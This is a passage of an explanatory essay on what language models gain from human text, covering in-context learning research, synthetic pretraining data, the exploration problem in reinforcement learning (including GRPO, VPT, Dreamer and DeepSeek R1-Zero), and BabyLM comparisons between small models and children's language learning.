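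The linguist Tim Hunter objected that Kallini's study never compared the counting rule with a rule based on nested phrases, the contrast that mattered to Chomsky. Two studies in 2025 reached different results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues trained models on 12 languages and found that GPT-2 usually learned a real language more easily than its altered version, but learned some altered languages more easily than some real ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues used the same method with more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned both versions equally well. All of this work used small models. Such models may learn human-like grammar slightly more easily, but that probably explains very little of what a model gains from text.

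### Where in-context learning comes from

Levine's account would suggest that models learn from examples in their input because they have copied people who do so. But Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, produced this ability without any human prose. They trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence showed eight pictures with number labels, then a ninth whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising the labels. In some sequences, which the researchers called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could instead find the label there.

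Chan and colleagues tested which strategy a model had learned by showing it two characters it had never seen, with four examples of each and the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. Memory could not help here, and guessing would be right half the time. Another test used familiar characters but left the answer out of the context, so only memory could help.

Learning from context became stronger as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of characters increased from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, which the researchers reached by rotating and flipping the pictures. The model needed both bursty sequences and many characters. Learning from context also improved when a character's label could change between sequences but not within one, or when a character appeared in many people's handwriting. All of these changes make memorising harder or less useful, while looking back at the context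 still works.

Ordinary text has the same properties. Most pages don't contain the word "kayak", but a page that uses it once will probably use it again. Languages also have a huge number of rare words. And a word like "bank" changes its meaning from one document to another but seldom within one.

Up to this point, models that learned from context were bad at remembering labels, and the reverse. Language models can do both. Chan and colleagues got both in one model by making some characters much more common than others, according to Zipf's law:

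frequency of the item at rank x ∝ 1 / x^α

With α = 0, all characters were equally common, and the model learned only from context. With a large α, it memorised the few common characters and stopped using the context. With α around 1, it memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an α of about 1. However, the researchers warn that the best value may depend on the details of training.

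The type of network also mattered. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence through a single running memory, on the same data with the same number of weights. These networks never did better than chance at learning from context.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the question using text instead of labeled characters. An induction head is a model component that completes repeated pairs. If a text has mentioned "Polar Inuit" and the word "Polar" appears again, the head raises the probability of "Inuit". The researchers generated text from English word-pair statistics, controlling how often a word from an earlier pair came back and how often its earlier partner followed it. Across 60 small models, they found a fairly sharp boundary between combinations that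 produced induction heads and those that didn't. The partner's reliability mattered more than twice as much as the frequency of repetition, and the heads never formed when the earlier partner followed only one time in ten.

Zipf's law mattered less than Chan's experiment might suggest. In fully artificial languages, the shape of the frequency distribution made a difference only near the boundary. There, heads formed only when the language had both a Zipf distribution and groups of words that behaved alike, comparable to nouns or verbs.

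These heads form very early in training. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the moment from the number of texts the model processes at once, *B*, and the length of each text in tokens, *C*:

tokens needed ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, this comes to about 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference, at least from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 300,000 times those 46 million, so a large model has this mechanism for nearly all of its training.

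Completing pairs is a simple skill and may not be what lets a model translate after a few examples. Aoyama and colleagues mention evidence that a different kind of component enables this translation. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) raises the related concern that adding passages of copied text to the training data might strengthen induction heads without making the model depend on them.

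The properties of training data that help a model may also harm it. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) finds, through mathematical analysis backed by experiments, that data with many rare items helps a model pick the right task when conditions change but makes it generalise worse, especially when training data is limited.

If the cause is statistical, the ability should also appear in models that never saw human language. Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, tested this with 100 simple operations on strings of eight ones and zeros, such as reversing the string or swapping its halves. They translated the strings into symbols that each model could read, for example DNA letters for a model of genomes and amino acids for a model of proteins. The model saw worked examples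 and then had to apply the operation to a new string. As a control, Breslow and colleagues shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the model saw the same answers paired with the wrong inputs. These are the results with the largest number of examples:

| Training data | Accuracy with correct pairs | Accuracy with shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 30.0% | 16.1% |
| Genomes | 33.2% | 15.2% |
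| Integer sequences | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| Images | 43.5% | 18.3% |
| Time series | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Proteins | 26.4% | 16.5% |

All six models did better with the correct pairs, so they had learned something about the operation itself. The accuracies can't be used to rank the kinds of data, because some models had an advantage on certain operations. The image model, for instance, was unusually good at reversing strings. The operations that gained most from correct examples tended to be the same across models, except in the image model.

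Nobody wrote the genomes or the proteins, so copying human learners can't explain those results. Yet structured data aren't always enough. A model trained on chess games gained nothing from correct pairs, and one trained on piano music gained only about one percentage point. Both models were small, at about 50 million weights, and Breslow and colleagues concede that presenting the task better might have produced larger gains.

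### Training on data without human meaning

Researchers can also find out what human content contributes by removing it. Several groups have trained a model first on data from a simple program and then on ordinary text, and compared it with a model trained only on the text.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on patterns from a 12-by-12 grid. Each cell is in one of ten states, and at every step a rule sets its next state from its own state and its neighbours'. The rule is a small neural network with random weights, and every training sequence gets a new one. The researchers used a file-compression program to discard patterns that were too predictable. To predict the next grid, the model has to infer the rule from the previous grids in the sequence. Remembering rules from earlier sequences doesn't help, so this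 is an extreme version of the conditions that Chan and colleagues found to favour learning from context.

After 164 million tokens of these patterns, the models trained on ordinary web text, mathematics or code. Lee and colleagues measured the benefit in perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Models that had started with the patterns generally ended with a perplexity 4 to 6 per cent lower than models that had not, and reached the same perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast.

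With the grid stage, a model with 3 billion weights and 98 billion tokens of text learned 1.6 times faster. It therefore needed only about 98 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 61 billion tokens to match the model without that stage, so 164 million tokens of meaningless patterns saved about 37 billion tokens of human writing. The effect on the loss was more modest, because progress late in training is so slow that even a small reduction takes a lot of text. If the perplexity would otherwise have been 16, a 6 per cent reduction lowers the loss from 4 bits per token to about 3.91. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens starts at 15.6 bits, so the human text accounts for nearly all of the drop.

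Lee and colleagues also tried using ordinary web text in the first stage. Models that started on grids did better, even when the others started on ten times as much text. This doesn't mean that models learn more from grids than from writing, because every model then trained on billions of tokens of text. Starting with text adds a little more of the same data, while starting with grids gives a model practice at something it learns slowly from text.

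The gains on reasoning tests varied. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On BigBench-Lite, a mix of tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. There was no reliable difference on a programming test.

The kind of artificial data matters a great deal. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) used formal languages, sets of strings that follow exact rules. Strings of correctly matched brackets worked better as a first stage than natural text, but strings made of a random sequence and its copy didn't reduce the loss on English. That counts against the idea that copying alone is the useful skill. Matching brackets requires a model to keep track of which brackets are still open, as a reader keeps track of a sentence interrupted by a clause. Too much of this training did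 harm, and the most efficient bracket language worked best with only 500 training steps, or roughly 30 million tokens.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found clear gains from just 2 to 4 million tokens of data generated by simple procedures. Lee and colleagues had traced most of the gain in their study to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. *Procedural Pretraining* found that attention was important for code, but that the layers that process each token separately were the important ones for natural language. The two studies used different data, and nobody has yet resolved the disagreement.

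*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) went further and used no human data. A model trained through self-play learned six tasks from context, including reversing a string, recalling a stored item and finding the largest number in a list. Models trained on random programs or random grammars didn't learn all six. A model trained on one kind of grammar recalled items well but did poorly on the other tasks.

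A model can therefore learn much of the ability to find patterns in its input without human writing, though text is a rich source of practice. How much artificial data helps depends on the measure. In Lee's largest experiment, it replaced more than a third of the text needed to reach a given loss, but lowered the final loss by less than a tenth of a bit per token. None of the artificial data could have taught a model what bread is or how a chemist would explain why it rises.

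## Why trial-and-error learning needs a good starting point

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so it can't begin until the learner has earned some reward. A child who already speaks can try several explanations of why bread rises until the teacher nods, but a language model with random weights produces only strings of unrelated tokens. None of them earns a reward, and even many failures give almost no hint about which string would. Researchers call this the exploration problem.

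### The update when every attempt fails

A policy is the set of probabilities with which a learner chooses its actions. For a language model, the policy π gives a probability to every possible answer *y*, and the weights θ determine those probabilities. Most RL on language models uses some version of the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(*y*) × ∇ log π(*y*) ]

J is the model's average reward, R(*y*) is the reward for the answer *y*, and E means the average over answers the model produces. The gradient ∇J is the direction of change in the weights that raises the average reward fastest, and ∇ log π(*y*) is the direction that makes *y* more likely. The training program samples answers from the model, multiplies each answer's direction by its reward, averages the results, and moves the weights in that direction.

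Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If every answer in the sample is wrong, every term in the update is zero and the weights don't change. A reward of −1 for wrong answers would change the weights, but it would hardly help, because it would only make the sampled answers slightly less likely, and nearly all the other answers are wrong too.

More recent methods have the same weakness. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one called GRPO to train the reasoning models that it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The program samples a group of answers to each question and replaces each answer's reward *r* with its advantage:

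A = (*r* − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers per question. If one answer is right, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the right answer gets an advantage of 3.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. GRPO also has a term that keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself, but that term contains no information about the question.

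### How long a random search would take

Take a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and one particular answer that is 20 tokens long. If the model gives every token the same probability, its chance of producing that answer is

(1/50,000)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹⁴

With a billion attempts per second since the Big Bang, the chance of a single success would be below one in 10⁶⁷. In practice a grader would accept many wordings, but with a billion billion acceptable answers of the same length, the chance per attempt would still be about 10⁻⁷⁶.

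A pretrained model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time can start RL at once. It needs 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 attempts on average to get its first success, and a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 per cent.

The same comparison can be made in bits. A uniform guess corresponds to 15.6 bits per token, or 312 bits for the 20-token answer. The pretrained model's 5 per cent success rate on that answer corresponds to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. Pretraining has therefore removed about 308 of the 312 bits, leaving about four for RL.

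Pretraining can get this far because partial progress lowers the loss, as it did with the invoice total. With a pass-or-fail reward, a fluent wrong answer gets the same score as gibberish.

### How much one result can teach

Even when successes do occur, each result contains little information. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, a single pass or fail teaches on average at most

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

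bits. This is the binary entropy of the result:

| Success rate | Bits per attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 |
| 10⁻⁹⁴ | about 3 × 10⁻⁹² |

When a model's success rate is 0.1 per cent, a success provides about 10 bits of information. But 999 in 1,000 attempts fail, and each failure provides almost none because it was almost certain, so the average is about 0.011 bits per attempt. The average is the same for a question that the model gets right 99.9 per cent of the time. The model learns most from questions it gets right about 50 per cent of the time, so developers have to find harder ones as it improves.

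Pretraining provides much more information than RL. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, calculates that a model can gain at most 16 bits from each token early in pretraining and about 3 bits later on, but less than one bit from an entire RL attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that attempts often run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that writing them one token at a time is less efficient than processing existing text in parallel. A solution of 10,000 tokens gives at most one bit through RL, while the same length of human text could give 30,000 bits late in pretraining.

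DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, its rewards for correct answers could supply at most 5.3 million bits, or 0.67 megabytes. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 3 bits each, those tokens could supply 44 trillion bits, about eight million times as much.

Both totals are upper limits, and the bits are not equally useful. Much of the information in a web page concerns the writer's choice of words, whereas every pass or fail concerns the ability the developers want. A few million pass-or-fail bits may be enough to make a model use its better methods more often, but they are far too few to also teach English, algebra and programming to a network that starts with random weights.

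### Agents that started without pretraining

Karpathy ran into the exploration problem during OpenAI's early years. He told Patel that he had doubted whether playing games would ever lead to a system that could do an accountant's job. He worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as part of a project called Universe. The agent typed and clicked more or less at random, and it earned rewards too rarely to learn anything useful. An agent that can't read can't tell that a button marked "Submit" is more likely to be useful than any other part of the screen.

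He now thinks the project came far too early, because the network lacked the representations that language models acquire in pretraining. Developers of today's computer-using agents start from a language model. This is one participant's recollection, and networks and RL methods have also improved since then, so we can't tell from Universe how much of the difference between it and today's agents is due to pretraining.

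A later OpenAI comparison comes much closer to showing this. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play Minecraft, a game where players dig up materials and make tools from them. The agents saw the screen and used a mouse and keyboard, taking 20 actions per second. To cut one log from a tree, a player must hold down the attack button for 60 actions in a row. An agent that presses it at random half the time has a (½)⁶⁰ chance of doing so, or about 10⁻¹⁸. Even if such an agent had faced a tree for an entire RL run of about 14 billion frames, its chance of getting one log would have been about one in 80 million.

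The internet has a vast amount of Minecraft video, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while a program logged their key presses and mouse movements. They trained a network on about 2,000 hours of these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. The network identified key presses with 90.6 per cent accuracy, and they used it to label 70,000 hours of online video. A second network then learned to predict each action from the earlier frames alone, much as a language model predicts the next token.

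This pretrained network played poorly. In an hour it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, the workbench that most later tools require, while the paid players made 5.44. But it did cut logs and make planks, so RL had something to reward. The researchers then set the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with rewards for each item along the way, and ran the same RL procedure from three starting points:

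| Starting point | Final reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Almost none | Occasional sticks, from breaking leaves |
| Online video | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Online video, then more training on early-game videos | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

The agent with random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. The second agent got much further before it had the same difficulty. It could build a furnace but never learned to smelt iron in it. Baker and colleagues think this was because the pretrained network was too unlikely to smelt an ingot even when it had everything it needed. The third agent had extra training on videos of players starting new worlds, which was enough for it to learn to smelt iron. It made iron pickaxes in over 80 per cent of games and collected diamonds in almost 20 per cent. Human players with the same goal managed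 57 and 15 per cent, though they made the diamond pickaxe more often than the agent did, in 12 per cent of games.

A learner can also lose a good starting point during RL. While an agent is still earning rewards for logs and planks, its latent ability to make a pickaxe goes unrewarded, and training updates can erase it. Baker and colleagues prevented this by penalizing the agent for moving too far from the pretrained network. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 games.

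The task and the RL procedure stayed the same, so the starting weights are the best explanation for these differences. But the agents learned from human play rather than from writing, so the experiment supports the general value of human examples and provides little evidence about text in particular.

### Starting RL from a base model

R1-Zero provides the corresponding evidence for text. Developers had usually shown a model many worked solutions before starting RL. DeepSeek skipped that step because its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored. Their only instruction to the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was to write out its reasoning and then its answer. A program checked its answers to math problems and ran its code against test cases. The model received rewards for correct answers and for following the required format.

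On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although the training did not directly reward these habits.

The starting score of 15.6 per cent matters as much as the final one. If the model has that chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of 16 attempts will be right 93 per cent of the time. RL therefore had successes to reinforce from the beginning, though researchers disagree about whether it gave the model new abilities.

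R1-Zero began RL without demonstrations of reasoning, but DeepSeek says its base model was pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code, which included many examples of step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek credits this exposure with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones. The pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but some pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so a little of the reasoning may have come from other models.

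DeepSeek began training its second model, R1, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. After its first round of RL, R1 scored 74.0 per cent on AIME, slightly below R1-Zero. The comparison isn't exact, because DeepSeek had also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowers performance. Still, with a base model this strong, the examples seem to have improved readability more than mathematical performance.

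Weaker base models are a different matter. DeepSeek reports that RL brought no meaningful gains when it tried base models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists later results for two models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. In some cases the developers applied RL directly. In others they first trained the model to imitate solutions written by R1. These are the AIME 2024 scores:

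| Base model | RL directly | Imitation of R1 only | Imitation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.7% and 43.3% | 55.5% | 59.1% to 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Base | 47.0% and 60.4% | 72.6% | 79.7% |

With both base models, RL reached a higher score when it started from a model already trained on good solutions. The pretrained weights were the same in each row, so the extra examples are a likely cause. Part of the gain may come from differences in the questions and methods each team used. Those differences alone account for a gap of more than 13 points between the two direct results for the 32-billion-weight model.

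A small base model can also do well without imitating R1. Xiaomi applied RL directly to its own MiMo-7B-Base and reached 56.4 per cent, well above the 47 per cent DeepSeek got from a Qwen model more than four times the size. So model size alone doesn't determine how much RL can achieve. What the base model learned in pretraining probably matters a great deal, but the survey gives no scores from before RL, so we can't tell how much of Xiaomi's score the base model could already reach without it.

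### Minecraft diamonds without human data

Agents can also learn to reach rewards without pretraining on human data. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained their system, DreamerV3, to find diamonds in Minecraft, starting from random weights and using no recordings of human play. All ten agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, about 58 days of continuous play at 20 steps per second. Each agent needed one graphics processor for nine days, while Video PreTraining had used 720 processors for nine days.

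Dreamer learns from every frame, including those that bring no reward. One of its networks, the world model, predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after each action. A second network chooses actions and is trained on 16-step sequences that the world model generates. A third estimates the rewards that would come later. In tests, Dreamer's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on predicting rewards. Like a language model in pretraining, Dreamer gets most of its knowledge from prediction, but it has to collect the data itself.

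The rewards also led the agent toward the diamond in stages, with one point for each of 12 items, starting with a log and going on through planks, a wooden pickaxe and iron ore. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of getting each item once it has the one before. It would earn a reward given only for the diamond in one game in a trillion (10¹²). With a reward at each stage, it gets a log in one game in ten, learns to do so reliably, and can then work on planks with the same odds.

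Finally, the researchers made the controls easier. A single command crafted an item, so the agent didn't have to drag materials around a menu. Blocks also broke faster than in the normal game. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues explain in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) that an agent that chooses its actions partly by chance could not feasibly learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps. Breaking blocks faster removed the obstacle that had made collecting a single log so improbable in OpenAI's experiment.

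Other algorithms show how much the milestones and easier controls contributed. Hafner and colleagues tested three standard RL methods in the same environment. None found a diamond, but they averaged between 5.1 and 7.1 points per game, compared with 9.1 for Dreamer, and the stronger ones got as far as an iron pickaxe, the last item before the diamond. OpenAI's agent with random weights was also rewarded for intermediate items but never reliably collected the first one. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the easier controls probably explain much of why the standard methods got further than OpenAI's agent. Dreamer's world model explains the remaining step from an iron pickaxe to a diamond.

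At the end of training, Dreamer's agents collected a diamond in only 0.4 per cent of games. OpenAI's best agent did so in almost 20 per cent, with the full controls and a third of the time per game. Dreamer also relied partly on human knowledge, since people who knew the game had chosen the milestones and simplified the controls.

To train a language model from random weights by trial and error, engineers would have to reward the first recognisable word, then the first grammatical phrase, and so on up to a correct proof. Training on human text makes these intermediate rewards unnecessary, because any improvement in predicting the text lowers the loss.

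Dreamer 4, a later system in the same series, took on the diamond task with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, which require about 24,000 actions from an experienced player to get a diamond. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learned from a fixed set of recorded play instead of exploring the game. The paper's reason is that letting a half-trained agent explore is often infeasible outside a game. With a physical robot, for example, somebody has to keep it safe, reset the scene after each attempt and supply the rewards.

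## Text-trained models compared with children

Pretraining gives a language model the starting point that RL needs, but it takes far more language than any child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts a child's share at 2 to 7 million words a year, counting overheard speech. That makes 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which the researchers round up to 100 million. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens:

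15 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 150,000

This factor divides tokens by words. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so counting both in words gives a factor closer to 110,000, or about 470,000 for a child at the bottom of the range. A model is also usually trained on most of its text only once or a few times, while a child may hear the same bedtime story fifty times.

Text-trained models and children don't end up knowing the same things, and this matters more than the exact factor. Llama 3's training text covered tax law, organic chemistry and programming, in many languages. A 12-year-old knows one or two languages and some school subjects. Much of the text therefore gave the model knowledge that no child has. The child has also learned a great deal without words.

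### LeCun's count of what a child sees

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, tried to put a number on that wordless learning in 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. If each fibre carries one byte per second, the child has received

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

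Llama 3's training text is 6 × 10¹³ bytes, at about four bytes per token. That is roughly half the data that Yann LeCun estimates a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes. In an earlier version of the estimate, he assumed that each optic nerve fiber carries ten bytes per second and concluded that the child had seen 50 times as much data as the largest language models. He argues from this comparison that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence, and that machines need to learn from something like video.

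The calculation shows that children aren't short of data, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use. A child who sits in a quiet kitchen for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes by LeCun's count, as much as 1.2 billion written words, and nearly all of it repeats what the child saw a second earlier. LeCun replies that prediction needs redundancy, because nothing can be learned from a signal with no regularities. He is right, but that redundancy also means the signal contains much less information than its size suggests.

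Other ways of counting give very different totals. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimated in 2024 that human behaviour, such as typing or speaking, proceeds at about 10 bits per second. At that rate, 16,000 hours come to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's figure. Their estimate measures what people do with information rather than what they learn from it, so it isn't the right measure either.

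Children blind from birth are a better test, because they receive almost none of the visual data in LeCun's byte count yet learn to talk and reason well. Touch, hearing and their own movements evidently supply enough. The case for learning from the physical world therefore doesn't depend on the amount of visual data, and counting bytes can't settle how much a model loses by learning from text.

### Learning words from one child's recordings

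In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on a small part of one child's experience. A boy in Australia had worn a head-mounted camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months, for 61 hours in all, or about 1 per cent of his waking time. The researchers paired 600,000 frames from the video with 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly his parents' speech. They trained the network to give a high score to a frame and an utterance that had occurred together and a low score to a mismatched pair.

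They then gave the network a word and four pictures from the boy's recordings. It chose the right picture 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the network, since the test pictures came from the same camera and house as its training data. On clean pictures of objects it had mostly never seen, the network scored only 34.7 per cent.

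The recordings contained about a quarter of a million words, so a learner can pick up some names for things from very little language if the things are in view. Vong's model had no built-in knowledge of language. But people had already separated the speech into words for it, which infants have to do themselves, and the test didn't require grammar.

### Grammar from 100 million words

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests grammar. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words. A smaller track allows 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. Entrants can use their own text or the organisers' collection, which draws on film subtitles, children's books, recorded conversations and simplified Wikipedia articles. Speech addressed to children made up 5 per cent of the first collection and had grown to 29 million words by the third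 round.

The main test is BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. For example, a model should give "the boxes by the door are heavy" a higher probability than "the boxes by the door is heavy". Guessing scores 0.50. In the first year the winner was ELC-BERT, a model from the University of Oslo, and the organisers compared it with Llama 2, an earlier Meta model with 70 billion weights that had trained on 2 trillion tokens:

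| Test | ELC-BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Extra pairs on questions and dialogue | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GLUE (understanding short texts) | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| MSGS (preference for grammatical rules) | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Weighted total | 0.74 | 0.71 |

ELC-BERT's overall lead over Llama 2 depends on MSGS. In that test, a model learns to sort sentences from examples that fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, such as whether the word "the" appears. New sentences then show which rule it learned. MSGS counts for 20 per cent of the total, so ELC-BERT's 0.21 advantage there adds 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.042 points, more than its whole lead of 0.03. Llama 2 was also at a disadvantage on GLUE, where it had only a few examples in its input while the small models were trained on each task.

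The BLiMP scores are the more important result. Llama 2 was trained on about 15,000 times as much text and scored no better, so most of that text can't have been necessary for learning ordinary English grammar.

### What improved the small models

The biggest gains came from changes to the network and the training task. Most of the best entries are masked models, which predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. On BLiMP, ELC-BERT scored 0.80 after 10 million words, while GPT-2, which predicts the next word, scored 0.75 after 100 million. One plausible reason is that a masked model can hide different words each time it goes through the text, so it can learn more from the same sentence. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, trains on both masked and next-word prediction and scored 0.86.

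Repeating the training text also helped. In the first two years of the BabyLM Challenge, entrants could repeat it as often as they liked, and those who used more computation tended to do better. The organisers considered hundreds of repetitions unlike anything in childhood, and they also wanted groups with little money to have a chance. So from 2025 a model in the larger track could process at most 1 billion words, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in that track beat a GPT-BERT model the organisers trained under the same limit. The best entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, against 63.0 for GPT-BERT. Among models trained on 10 million words, the winner beat GPT-BERT by one point.

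Several ideas borrowed from childhood improved the models little. Many teams ordered the text from easy to hard, which brought no consistent improvement. In 2024 no model trained with pictures beat the organisers' baselines. The 2025 round allowed a larger model to act as a teacher. In the winning pair, the small model continued a story and was trained by reinforcement learning on the teacher's scores for coherence, readability and creativity. It still did worse than the best models that simply trained on text.

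The 2026 rules allow such teachers in both of the main English tracks. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the teacher stands in for a parent or another child. The teacher's text counts toward the word limit, and the small model cannot be given the teacher's internal numbers or its probabilities for each word. But the permitted teachers include Llama models trained on trillions of tokens, so an entry that uses one cannot show what a model can learn from 100 million words alone.

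### What the small models still lack

The small models remain very weak on everyday knowledge. In EWoK, a test of basic facts about objects, places and people, a model chooses between two options, so guessing scores 50 per cent. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a best score of 58.4. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest score in the 100-million-word track was 59.54 in September 2026. A model trained on 10 million words ranked sixth of 127 with 52.93.

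A five-year-old has gained much of their knowledge of the physical and social world by handling things and dealing with people, while a model trained on a small amount of text has only that text to learn from. This suggests that a large model needs most of its text to learn what a child learns in other ways, since a model can learn common grammar from about as many words as a child hears. The models' small size may also lower their scores on EWoK, a test of this world knowledge, where the best entry had at most 304 million weights.

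Small models also struggle to learn from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues dropped a plan to test this. The likely reason they gave is that induction heads, the components that complete repeated pairs, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This explanation may be wrong. A formula fitted by Aoyama and colleagues predicts that these heads appear after about 35 million tokens in the organisers' own GPT-2 model, because it processes few texts at once. If that prediction is correct, the small models have the mechanism but lack something else.

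It is less clear how well these models know grammar. Wilcox (2025), an article by organisers of the challenge, concludes that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way people do. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) are more sceptical. Their comparison of nine studies, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, found that no model trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently reached human level.

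Doubts that grammar can be learned from examples alone mostly concern rare constructions. To turn "the dog that can bark will eat" into a question, an English speaker moves "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would say "can the dog that bark will eat?" Children seldom hear sentences that rule out this simpler rule, yet they learn the right one. Chomsky argues from this "poverty of the stimulus" that children must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider.

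The small models tend to fail on these constructions. GPT-2 scored 0.65 on a set of them after training on 10 million words, and it barely beat chance on questions even with 50 million. Two kinds of network trained on transcripts of conversations with children also failed to learn the main-clause rule. Bazin and colleagues say that these results don't vindicate Chomsky, since a better model might succeed. But researchers who cite language models to refute his argument can't use BabyLM as evidence.

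The gap between GPT-BERT and humans on BLiMP depends on how human accuracy is measured. Individual paid evaluators agreed with the expected answer about 89 per cent of the time, 2.5 points more than GPT-BERT. Their majority answer was right 96 per cent of the time, ten points more than the model. Children are said to reach adult-like grammar by the age of five. Bazin and colleagues estimate that they have heard about 50 million words by then, while the estimate behind the challenge implies between 10 and 35 million. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has therefore had at least 20 times as much exposure as a five-year-old.

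Other results also suggest that the models learn differently from children. GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they had trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or on the same amount of Wikipedia. The order in which the 2026 GPT-2 baseline learned words correlated negatively with the order in which children learn them. Raha Askari and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks an unspoken rule of conversation, such as staying relevant.

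### Giving a network a head start

If children need so few examples because they start with useful expectations, engineers could try to give a network the same advantage. A prior is what a learner brings to a task before it sees any data. The genome is large enough to encode a prior, though too small to specify every connection in a brain.

Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths built a prior for language into a network and published the results in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They began with a program that generates artificial languages from simple rules, such as repeating a pattern or putting one phrase inside another. They trained the network on a few strings from one language, tested it on new strings, and then adjusted its starting weights so that it would learn the next language faster. After many thousands of languages, the starting weights contained the program's assumptions about which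 rules are likely.

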